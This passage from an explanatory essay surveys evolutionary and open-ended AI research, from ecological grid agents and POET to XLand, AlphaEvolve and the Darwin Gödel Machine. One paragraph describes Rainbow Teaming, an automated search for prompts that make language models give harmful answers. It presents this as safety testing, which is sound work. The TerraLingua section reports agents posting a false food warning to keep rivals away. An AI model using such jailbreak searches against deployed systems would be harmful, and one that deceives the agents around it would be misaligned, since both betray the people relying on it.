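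Gupta and colleagues call their result a stronger form of the effect because fitness depended only on performance at the end of practice, not on how fast a creature learned. That slightly overstates the difference, since practice always stopped after 5 million steps and a body that was hard to control would still be clumsy when the computer scored it. Their physical explanation is that later bodies were more stable and used less energy for their weight, and that bodies that used less energy learned faster and performed better. *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) supports the general finding with evolving robots. The improvement from learning grew over the generations, and it grew more than in robots whose bodies stayed fixed.

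A hard environment can produce a body that makes new tasks easier to learn. But no creature carried what it learned from one task to the next. Each new task still required a reward written by people and at least a million steps of practice.

### Evolution without a score

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues removed both the reward and the learning in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Their project, led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute, is closer to Tierra, but its agents have senses and live in a landscape.

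The world is a grid with up to 1,024 cells on each side. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that new agents are made of. Every action uses a little water and energy. The water flows back downhill, and new energy slowly grows on loose biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, so an agent that dies on land leaves its biomass there until another agent eats it. Agents can rest, turn, step forward, eat, attack or reproduce, and those that survive long enough die of old age.

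Each agent chooses its actions using a small neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, called weights. Every population starts with random networks. A child inherits a colour, which other agents may be able to see, and its parent's network with a small random change to every weight. The networks have no memory and don't change during an agent's life.

All agents can sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. The researchers also gave some a compass, and others both a compass and a view of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells.

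The clearest results come from a map called Beach, with water along one side. In a typical run without a compass, agents multiplied in the water, wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died. Their bodies moved the biomass inland, where the survivors couldn't reach it. The population was almost gone after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at around 185,000.

When agents had a compass, the decline began in the same way. Then, at about 150,000 steps, some agents started to travel inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. The miners had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived until the run ended at 2 million steps. An agent doesn't need memory for these trips, because its water level can signal when to turn back.

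The researchers ran four populations for each combination of compass and world size:

| Cells per side | Starting agents | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

(One population in the smallest world learned to mine, in the evolutionary sense, and died out anyway.)

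A population counts as mining if the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak. In the largest world, the biomass fell by only 11 to 16%, while in the smallest it fell by about 80%. Mining emerged more reliably in large worlds, but populations there cleared a smaller share of the land, probably because much of it was too far from the water.

### What a larger world adds

Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 more populations on the same map to measure these effects. Populations in worlds 128 cells wide died out at about 25 times the rate of those in worlds 512 cells wide. Mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger worlds, and about 35 times as fast with a compass. (The main text says at one point that mining happens sooner in small worlds, but the statistical model in the appendix shows the opposite.)

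They also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones by dividing the same total area into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. Mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the 64 small ones. They conclude that scale changes the ecology and doesn't just reduce random variation.

This is right, but the explanation may be ordinary. A world 512 cells wide has room for 16 worlds that are each 128 cells wide. Suppose the agents in each of those 16 areas had a 25% chance of discovering how to mine. The chance of success in at least one area would be 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%, and the successful agents' descendants could then spread to the other 15. In separate worlds, every population has to make the discovery for itself before it dies out. Walsman gives a similar reason in an article from the institute, John (2026),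 *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, saying that a larger population is less likely to "get wiped out by something pathological early on".

In worlds 256 cells wide, populations that started with 128 agents evolved mining as often as those that started with 8,192, because the food supply brought them all to a similar size within 50,000 steps.

Vision made a large difference in a second map, which was all ocean. In worlds 512 cells wide, agents that could see spent 53% of their actions eating and 26% moving, against 40% and 42% for blind agents. Their populations were more than twice as large and varied much less from run to run. Bejjani and colleagues report that the advantage of vision grows with the size of the world. Dividing their average populations by the area shows where the growth comes from:

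| Cells per side | Agents per 1,000 cells, with vision | Agents per 1,000 cells, blind |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67 | 52 |
| 256 | 64 | 38 |
| 512 | 62 | 28 |
| 1,024 | 60 | 22 |

The agents that could see found food about equally well whatever the size of the ocean, while the blind ones did worse as it grew. This is possibly because blind agents tended to gather in the corners, and a larger ocean has less edge and corner for its area.

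Sighted agents also seem to have become more selective hunters. In the 512-cell worlds, they attacked in 1.5% of their actions and killed about three agents for every four attacks. Blind agents attacked three times as often and killed half as many per attack. The kill rate is an imperfect measure of skill, though, because one attack hits nine cells. Some blind populations averaged about one kill per attack, which crowding can produce without any aim. The kill rate also doesn't show whether the killers ate what their victims left behind.

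Even so, this is the best evidence so far that natural selection in a computer can connect senses to useful action. Nobody wrote a score that rewarded mining or hunting. People did supply the senses, the list of actions and the rules of the world, and some of those choices mattered a great deal. Populations died out when mutations were ten times larger or ten times smaller than usual.

Novelty is harder to find. In the largest Beach world, biomass built up again at the ends of the shore and local groups evolved mining a second time, but this repeated an earlier solution to the same problem. Typical smaller runs changed little after the miners cleared the beach, plateauing as runs did in Tierra and Avida. Unlike in some other experiments, the terrain didn't get harder as the agents improved.

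### Language-model agents in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a much smaller world with far more capable inhabitants. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. Each loses one unit of energy per step, gains energy from food, and lives for at most 100 steps. An agent can move, talk to its neighbours, give or steal energy, reproduce, and write notes that remain after its death for others to read and edit.

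A language model makes all the agent's decisions. At every step, it receives a written description of what the agent can see, along with a short memory it wrote on the previous step. The standard instructions say that the agent has no set goal but suggest exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting, among other things.

A child inherits only eight numbers, which describe traits such as honesty, dominance and the drive to reproduce. Each number has a 50% chance of mutating. Every agent uses the same ready-made language model, which has 32 billion parameters and never changes. The agents' abilities to read, plan, negotiate and understand a warning sign all came from gradient training on text, mostly written by people.

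The agents formed impressive-looking societies in which they shared food, divided up territory and wrote rules for each other. One posted a false warning about poor food in the south to keep the others away. Late in one run, some agents issued orders to report to a "command hub", and others replied with manifestos for freedom.

But evolution probably had very little to do with this. One group had a "Collaboration Wiki" by step 30, when the founders could still have been alive and selection had hardly begun. When the researchers removed the inherited traits, the notes were as complex as before. The average population in the standard condition lasted about 17 full lifespans, a short time for selection to work even on eight numbers.

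The notes could still evolve, since agents copied, changed and combined them. *TerraLingua* traces lines of descent up to 175 notes long, on average, in the standard condition. A language model judged the ancestry and novelty of the notes, and gave most of them a novelty score of zero. Only about 0.4% had medium or high novelty.

The notes didn't clearly help the agents survive either. These are averages over five runs, each of which could last up to 3,000 steps:

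| Condition | Steps survived | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot read the notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No suggestions about goals | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

Populations lasted longest when no agent could read the notes, perhaps because the model had less text to process. Agents that could see more of their own past did worse, even with plenty of food. Agents instructed to create wrote the most, but they neglected to eat and reproduce and soon died out.

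### Outside their own worlds

The miners on the beach would probably fail if someone reversed the map, because their networks can't change during their lives. Their compass is useful only because the water always lies in the same direction. With the sea on the other side, an agent that had inherited the habit of walking west to drink would walk further inland and die. If it reproduced first, its descendants might adapt. Bejjani and colleagues found a hint of this dependence on simple rules when they evolved new populations on other maps. With a compass, all four populations mined on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. Only two of four did so around a lake, where no such rule works.

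By the first section's definition of adaptive integration, these agents have perception and action working together, but no memory, no learning, and no goals beyond those their habits imply. Gupta and colleagues' creatures could learn a new task, but only with a new reward and a great deal of practice, while Betty the crow bent her wire without either. Of the agents described here, only those in *TerraLingua* could plausibly cope in a different world if given a written description of it, because they have a language model.

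These results don't show that evolved agents must stay so limited. The largest ocean runs had about 63,000 agents. Assuming two operations per weight for each decision, their networks together performed about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, about 25 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. According to John, Walsman says the project isn't meant as a way to engineer AI in the near term. He wants to know what it takes to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and whether that requires an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one, but says "We don't know yet."

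## Tasks that change with the learner in POET and XLand

The beach in Bejjani and colleagues' world didn't get harder as the miners improved, and Sims's swimmers only had to swim. On Earth, the problems evolve along with the animals. For example, trees with high leaves made long necks useful. Several groups have tried to reproduce this in a computer by changing the tasks as the learner improves. They were responding in part to the discovery that a fixed goal can keep a search from reaching what that goal rewards.

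### When rewarding progress backfires

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when, as here, a search rewarded for getting closer to the goal is unlikely to reach it.

The main example is a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the walls, four show roughly where the goal is, and a neural network turns the readings into movement. Fitness is a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends lead close to the goal, while the correct route initially takes the robot much further away. A robot stuck in a dead end near the goal therefore leaves more descendants than one that has started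 along the correct route.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It rewards robots for ending up where others haven't been:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ measure how much a robot's behaviour differs from that of the k most similar robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. In the mazes, the difference between two robots is the squared distance between the places where they finish. If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5, while one that finishes 40, 50 and 60 units away scores about 2,600. A robot that finishes in a dead end already full of other robots therefore scores almost nothing.

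All the runs used the same algorithm, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. They differed only in how they scored the robots. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

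In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about 56,000 tries on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar result from a more deceptive maze, which novelty search solved in 48 of 100 runs and goal-driven search never solved.

But novelty search failed nearly as badly once the outer walls were gone, because a robot could drive off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. So novelty search needs an environment in which the easiest way to do something new is to learn something useful. It also needs people to decide which differences count, though the method worked about as well when Lehman and Stanley compared 200 points along each robot's path instead of only the last one.

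These results weaken one of the advantages that Shulman and Bostrom said engineers have over natural selection, which is that engineers can reward intelligence directly. If the early steps towards intelligence don't look intelligent, engineers who select for intelligence will discard them. The harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida was an early step of this kind.

### Courses and walkers in POET

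Lehman and Stanley later worked with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune at Uber on a system that keeps goals but continually changes them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses made of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker has ten sensors for the terrain and 14 readings from its own body, and a network of about 2,800 weights moves its hips and knees. It earns points by moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

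POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker. The process is:

1. A course can reproduce once its walker scores 200. The computer copies eligible courses with random changes, such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It tries the parent course's walker on each new course. If the walker scores below 50, the course is too hard for now, and if it scores above 300, the course is too easy. The computer discards both kinds and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
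3. Each course that passes joins the population with a walker of its own. When there are more than 20 courses, the oldest drop out.
4. Every walker practises on its own course.
5. At intervals, the computer tries each walker on all the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

The walkers train by evolution strategies, which work much like gradient training. The courses evolve in the more usual sense. Each course inherits a few numbers, such as the height of its tallest stump, and POET copies the courses that suit the current walkers. Selection acts on the walkers only in the last step, when one walker replaces another.

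That last step can help in unexpected ways. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. After 400 rounds, its course produced a copy with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling. Its successor on that course eventually learned to stand up and jump, and at round 1,175 it moved back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling walker. After further practice, it scored 349 on flat ground. When the researchers let the kneeling walker practise for 3,000 rounds without bringing in walkers from other courses, it scored only 309 and never stood up.

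### Training directly on the hardest courses

Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers from scratch on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They ran the training five times on each course, for up to 16,000 steps each time.

| Course | Best score in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

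POET's own walkers had scored at least 230 in all of these environments. The new walkers learned to walk to the first serious obstacle and stop, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. One lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

To test whether starting with easier courses would have been enough, the researchers built a direct curriculum for each of a further set of targets. Each curriculum started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards the target course, with as much total practice as POET had used on the sequence of courses leading there. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. POET without transfers also solved none of the hardest group, whose gaps were at least twice as wide as those in a standard test and whose ground was at least 4.5 times as rough.

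The comparison favours POET in that all the targets were courses it had already solved, so it could not fail. POET might also have failed on courses that someone else chose, and Wang and colleagues say that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The experiment does show that some skills are very hard to learn by aiming at them, even with a sensible series of lessons. The comparison without transfers is better evidence about the cause, because it removes only that part of the process.

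POET can't keep producing novelty indefinitely, because the gaps and stumps have maximum sizes and the walker's body never changes. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the system to "max out" eventually. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the original as still having difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. The walkers also only walk, whatever the course. They have no memory of earlier steps, and a finished walker can't learn.

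### XLand's games

DeepMind's XLand offers far more tasks, set in a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms and movable objects, where up to three players pursue goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built the goals from about 200 simple statements about whether one object or player is near, on, holding or seeing another. For example, a player's goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or to keep the other player in sight. Combining the statements gives more than 10^37 different two-player games, and each can take place in more than 10^16 layouts of a medium-sized world.

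An agent sees the world from its own position, feels what it is holding and receives a description of its goal. It has a memory, but nobody tells it when it is scoring. Three processes shape it, on different timescales:

- Over seconds, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of its network by gradient training.
- Over hours, the computer selects tasks and agents. It proposes random tasks and keeps those that the agent can't yet do well but does better than a player pressing buttons at random. It also compares the agents in a population. If one is better across the board, its weights replace the other's, along with a mutated copy of the settings that decide which tasks are too easy or too hard.
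- Over days, a new generation of agents starts by imitating the best agent of the last one.

The researchers removed some of these parts to see what each contributed, using a score that reflects how well an agent does on its weaker tasks. Without selection among agents, the best agent's score fell by about 20%. When the choice of tasks no longer changed with the agent, the score fell by about 65%. Selection among tasks therefore contributed more than selection among agents, and in both cases the agents learned through gradient training.

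After five generations, the best agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved. This standard is low, because an agent can meet it by being in the right state for one moment out of 900. A more demanding test used 42 hand-designed tasks that had not appeared in training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points per task, where the maximum score was 900 or less, depending on the task.

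In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high platform with no ramp. It had never trained in such a world, because the generator always connected the levels. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not have been looking for a way up, and that throwing things may just be what it does when nothing else works. Even so, it recognised a useful accident and combined several skills to exploit it. Betty the crow's hook is more impressive because she shaped it, but both animal and agent used an object to get to something they couldn't otherwise reach.

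When the agent couldn't do a task well at first, more training often helped. A hundred million more steps took only about 30 minutes of computing and could greatly improve its performance, while agents trained from scratch often learned nothing. But each second of play in XLand is 7.5 steps, so a hundred million steps is about five months of play.

### Learning a new task as quickly as people do

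A later DeepMind agent needed much less. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which gets several trials at a new task and can use what happened in one trial to do better in the next. Its weights stay fixed during these trials, and it relies on earlier gradient training that produced a network able to learn from its own recent experience. During that training, the computer again selected tasks suited to the agent's level, but it did not select among agents.

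The researchers gave AdA and a group of people the same 30 hand-made tasks, all kept out of AdA's training. Both scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's, especially over the first few trials. AdA and the people differed systematically in the scores they could reach, so the researchers also rescaled the results by the best score of each.

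AdA had the large advantage of long practice with XLand's physics and with goals of this type. The people had experience of the real world, which helps with ramps and spheres but probably less with the controls. The result therefore shows that AdA can adapt at human speed in a world it already knew well. This is still the closest of these experiments to adaptive integration, because one agent sees, remembers, learns, pursues a goal and acts, all in tasks it had not trained on. The miners on the beach could not learn, and the block creatures and POET's walkers could not take on a new goal.

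Evolution deserves only part of the credit. Selection decided what AdA practised, and gradient training turned the practice into an ability to learn.

### Algorithms that generate AI

Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, made a general case for systems of this kind in a 2019 paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms. He argued that most AI researchers look for the components of intelligence one at a time and leave it to someone else to assemble them later. He proposed that algorithms instead design the learner's network, work out its learning rules, and generate the environments it learns in. POET was an attempt at the third of these.

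One of his reasons was that in machine learning, learned components have tended to outperform hand-designed ones. The standard example is image recognition, where people knew what a right answer looked like and could measure how often a program gave it. But nobody has a comparable measure of whether an environment will lead to intelligence. His other reason was that evolution on Earth, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, generated learners and environments together. Clune expected the approach to need a great deal of computing and hoped that engineers could take shortcuts, but how much these could save is as uncertain as it is for the evolution anchor.

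In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that superhuman AI needs open-endedness. They reasoned that a model trained on a fixed set of human data may learn what people know, but an AI that surpasses people has to keep producing knowledge that is new to humans. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable, a kind of definition that Zhu and Van Roy criticised.

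With that definition, the conclusion is hard to deny but less informative than it seems. An AI that kept making discoveries we could learn from would count as open-ended whether evolution or gradient training had produced it. The claim about fixed data is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. A large enough model might combine what people have written into discoveries that no person has made. Open-endedness is also a different goal from adaptive integration, since a visitor can find her way around a strange town without adding anything to human knowledge.

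### Who decides what can be a task?

People set the limits in both systems. A POET course can contain only its few types of obstacle, and an XLand goal can mention only the objects, players and floors that its designers put there. Wang and colleagues themselves wrote that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go would produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, and the same is true of obstacle courses.

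The enormous number of possible games in XLand doesn't resolve this objection. A game about purple spheres and a game about yellow cubes count as two, although an agent that can play one has nearly everything it needs to play the other. The count of different patterns in Hash Chemistry was misleading in the same way. XLand's agents trained on about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the possible games, and did well on many others, which suggests that the games have much in common.

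One reply is to let a language model invent the tasks. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) discusses Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft. A language model proposes Voyager's next goal and writes a short program to achieve it. Voyager keeps useful programs in a library and builds on them to reach later goals. Nobody has to list the goals, but Minecraft's rules still limit what Voyager can attempt. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that Clune helped develop, is less limited. Its language models write the program for a new simulated task, including the test for success, and judge whether the task is interesting enough to add. Code can describe many more situations than five types of obstacle can.

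Language models can also select tasks for other language models. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. One model serves as the mutation operator, the part of the search that makes the changed copies, and another judges which prompts work better. An archive keeps many different kinds of successful prompt, so that each can be a stepping stone to others. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models used the method to find weaknesses and to make the models safer. (Other systems, such as AlphaEvolve, have language models mutate programs instead of prompts.)

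These systems partly answer Packard and colleagues' worry that nobody can define "interesting". A language model doesn't need a definition, because its training text contains a great many examples of what people find interesting. It therefore supplies a human standard in a much more flexible form. Engineers may get useful curricula without writing them, but as with any search that starts from a language model, the results are weaker evidence about evolution. The model's judgments may also become the new limit on the search. If it rates a task as uninteresting, the search will drop the task, even if later progress depended on it.

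### Moving to another world

An agent that has practised on changing tasks should cope better with new ones, and the evidence within a single simulator mostly supports this. Samvelyan's MAESTRO method changes the opponents as well as the surroundings, choosing combinations on which the agent can still improve a lot. He tested agents on human-designed laser-tag arenas and copies of Formula 1 tracks, none of which had appeared in training, and reports that the method makes agents more robust. But the car and its controls were the same on the new tracks as in training.

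He also searched through tasks for failures in TiZero, a leading football-playing agent that others had trained. The search changed the positions on the field and kept the situations in which a different agent would have done much better than TiZero. It found many in various parts of the field, including one that involved the offside rule. An agent can evidently play very well against strong opponents and still have gaps that ordinary matches don't reveal.

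Momennejad and Raileanu argued in June 2026 that systems such as POET and XLand still learn to handle variation within one family of environments, and that their skills don't carry over to fundamentally different ones. Raileanu had worked on XLand. In their view, these agents can replay a skill in similar situations but rarely break it into parts they could recombine. They propose training networks to predict the next reusable operation in a solution, such as a comparison or a check, so that new solutions come from rearranging old parts.

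The slab against the platform counts slightly against this view, because the agent combined the separate skills of throwing, freezing and climbing in a new way. But this is one selected example, and all three skills came from XLand. A harder test would be whether the same agent could still find a way up in a game with unfamiliar objects and different controls.

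## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Tierra and Avida mutated programs at random, which works only in a programming language that tolerates random damage. A language model trained on human code can propose much better changes, even in the languages engineers use every day. In May 2025, two teams published evolutionary systems that use language models this way. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs for mathematical and engineering problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, evolves a program that writes code, including the code of its successors. This makes it a good place to look for evolution that speeds itself up.

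### The shared loop

Both systems repeat the same few steps:

```
archive = [first program, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a program from the archive
    edit   = language model's proposal, given the parent and its results
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    score  = automatic test of the child
    if the child works: add it to the archive with its score
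return the best program in the archive
```

People write the first program, the description of the task and the test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, describes the language model as the part that introduces variation and the test as the "fitness function". The archive also keeps programs that aren't the best so far, an idea familiar from novelty search, so a mediocre program can become the ancestor of an excellent one.

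*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes some refinements. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, so a new program can combine ideas from more than one of them. The language model usually answers with a patch, which quotes a passage of the parent program's code and gives its replacement. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many candidates, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds a better one. The system tests new programs on easy cases first, and only those that do well go on to harder ones.

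### Why informed edits need fewer trials

In one of Novikov and colleagues' examples, AlphaEvolve improves a program that trains an image classifier. The language model generates an edit that replaces the training method, Adam, with a variant called AdamW and sets the weight decay option to 0.0001. This edit inserts 20 characters. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^20, or about 4 × 10^39, possible strings of that length, not counting the choice of where in the file to put the characters.

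Many other edits would help too, so the true odds of a lucky improvement are much better than that, as they were for EQU in Avida. But selection can't build up this edit one character at a time, because a program with half an option in it doesn't run. The language model can write the whole edit at once because people invented AdamW and wrote about it. The parent's code and scores can also guide the model's edits, whereas a random mutation is equally likely to hit any part of a program, whatever is wrong with it.

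Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, shows how much the quality of the guesses may matter. FunSearch used small models trained only on code to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code, and it needs only thousands of proposals. The developers of both systems made this comparison, and the systems differ in other ways, such as how much background the prompt contains. Still, when Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a small language model and kept everything else the same, its results on matrix multiplication got worse.

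With fewer trials, each trial can take longer. FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each new program. This would matter for evolving general intelligence, which probably needs long tests.

Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution improved AlphaEvolve's results beyond what the language model could do alone. They gave the model the same first program every time, so that no improvement could build on an earlier one. On both problems they tried, this version did clearly worse than the full system with the same amount of computing, so inheritance and selection improved the results beyond what repeated guessing achieved.

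### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks constantly multiply. The ordinary method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. This method uses complex numbers, but it also works on matrices of real numbers.

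Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement in 56 years in this setting. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be used block by block on larger matrices, and a method like Strassen's is useful because it can. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with the new method at every level would take (48/49)^5, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's takes.

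AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the methods directly. It scored each version of the program by running it from several random starting points, then recording the fewest multiplications needed by any method the program found and how often the program reached that number. Across 15 mutations, the language model changed how the search began and added random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards multiples of one half. Evolution improved the search program while gradient descent did the searching, much as XLand combined them.

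The same approach beat the previous best result for 14 matrix sizes. For some of these, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the first program.

### Fifty open problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics where the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some property. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Many of the answers it matched were probably already optimal.

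Some of the improvements were tiny. A bound for a problem set by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. These results require little trust in Google because it published the constructions, which others can check.

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, and advised on how to formulate them. But the loop itself doesn't seem to need anything that only Google has. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

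### Gains in Google's own computing

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the systems that run its data centres and train its models.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain that Google reports |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | recovers 0.7% of all Google's computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which shortens training by 1% |
| Attention code, a core part of language models | 32% faster |
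| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | removes some unnecessary bits |

Google measured these gains itself, on machines that outsiders can't inspect. The 0.7% gain is probably the most convincing, because Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured it in operation. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by then. The circuit is the least impressive, because another design tool independently found the same simplification.

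The scheduling rule is short enough to work through. Suppose a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. The machine's score is

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, though the scheduler considers other objectives too. Suppose the job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free gives c = m = 0.25 and a score of −2.5. A machine with 4 cores and 64 GB free gives c = 0.5, m = 0.125 and a score of about −4.9. The first machine wins because it will still have cores and memory in balance afterwards. The second would have 56 GB left but only 2 cores to use it with, so some of that memory could go to waste.

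Google chose this formula over a system trained with reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read it. But the formula only ranks machines. Every run of AlphaEvolve produces one piece of code that does well on one test. Users can combine several measures in a test, but the resulting program doesn't need memory or goals unless the task requires them.

Finding the right test can also be hard. Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematical experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true, because writing a test is quicker than discovering that it rewards the wrong thing. Customers of the commercial version also have to do this work, since Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks them for working code and a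 set of measures to improve.

Gemini proposed the edits that sped up its own training, which is a kind of self-improvement, but a very weak one. Speeding up this code by 23% shortened training by 1%, so the code took up only about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Faster training also doesn't by itself make Gemini better at proposing edits.

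### A coding agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes self-improvement further. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

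What evolves is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it that contains its instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or replace the whole of it. From there, the process works as follows:

1. The computer picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, agents that already have many working children have a worse one, and no agent's chance is zero.
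2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to 200 tasks.

The rule for choosing parents gives agents with few children a better chance of being selected. In a simplified version, each agent's weight would be its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has seven children would get a weight of 5, while one that scores 30% and has no children would get a weight of 30 and be six times as likely to reproduce.

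The language model never changes. People wrote the tests, the archive and the rule for picking parents, and these don't change either. An agent inherits only code, most of which is for using the language model better.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A gap like this is normal when the best agent is chosen by its score on a small set of tasks, because part of that score is luck. The 50.0% may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

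The best agents could view part of a file and replace a few lines of it. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the top agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best closed-source ones. Since Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent very simple, some of the improvement was only catching up with ordinary engineering.

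### Removing the archive or the self-modification

To find out which parts of the process mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with some of them missing.

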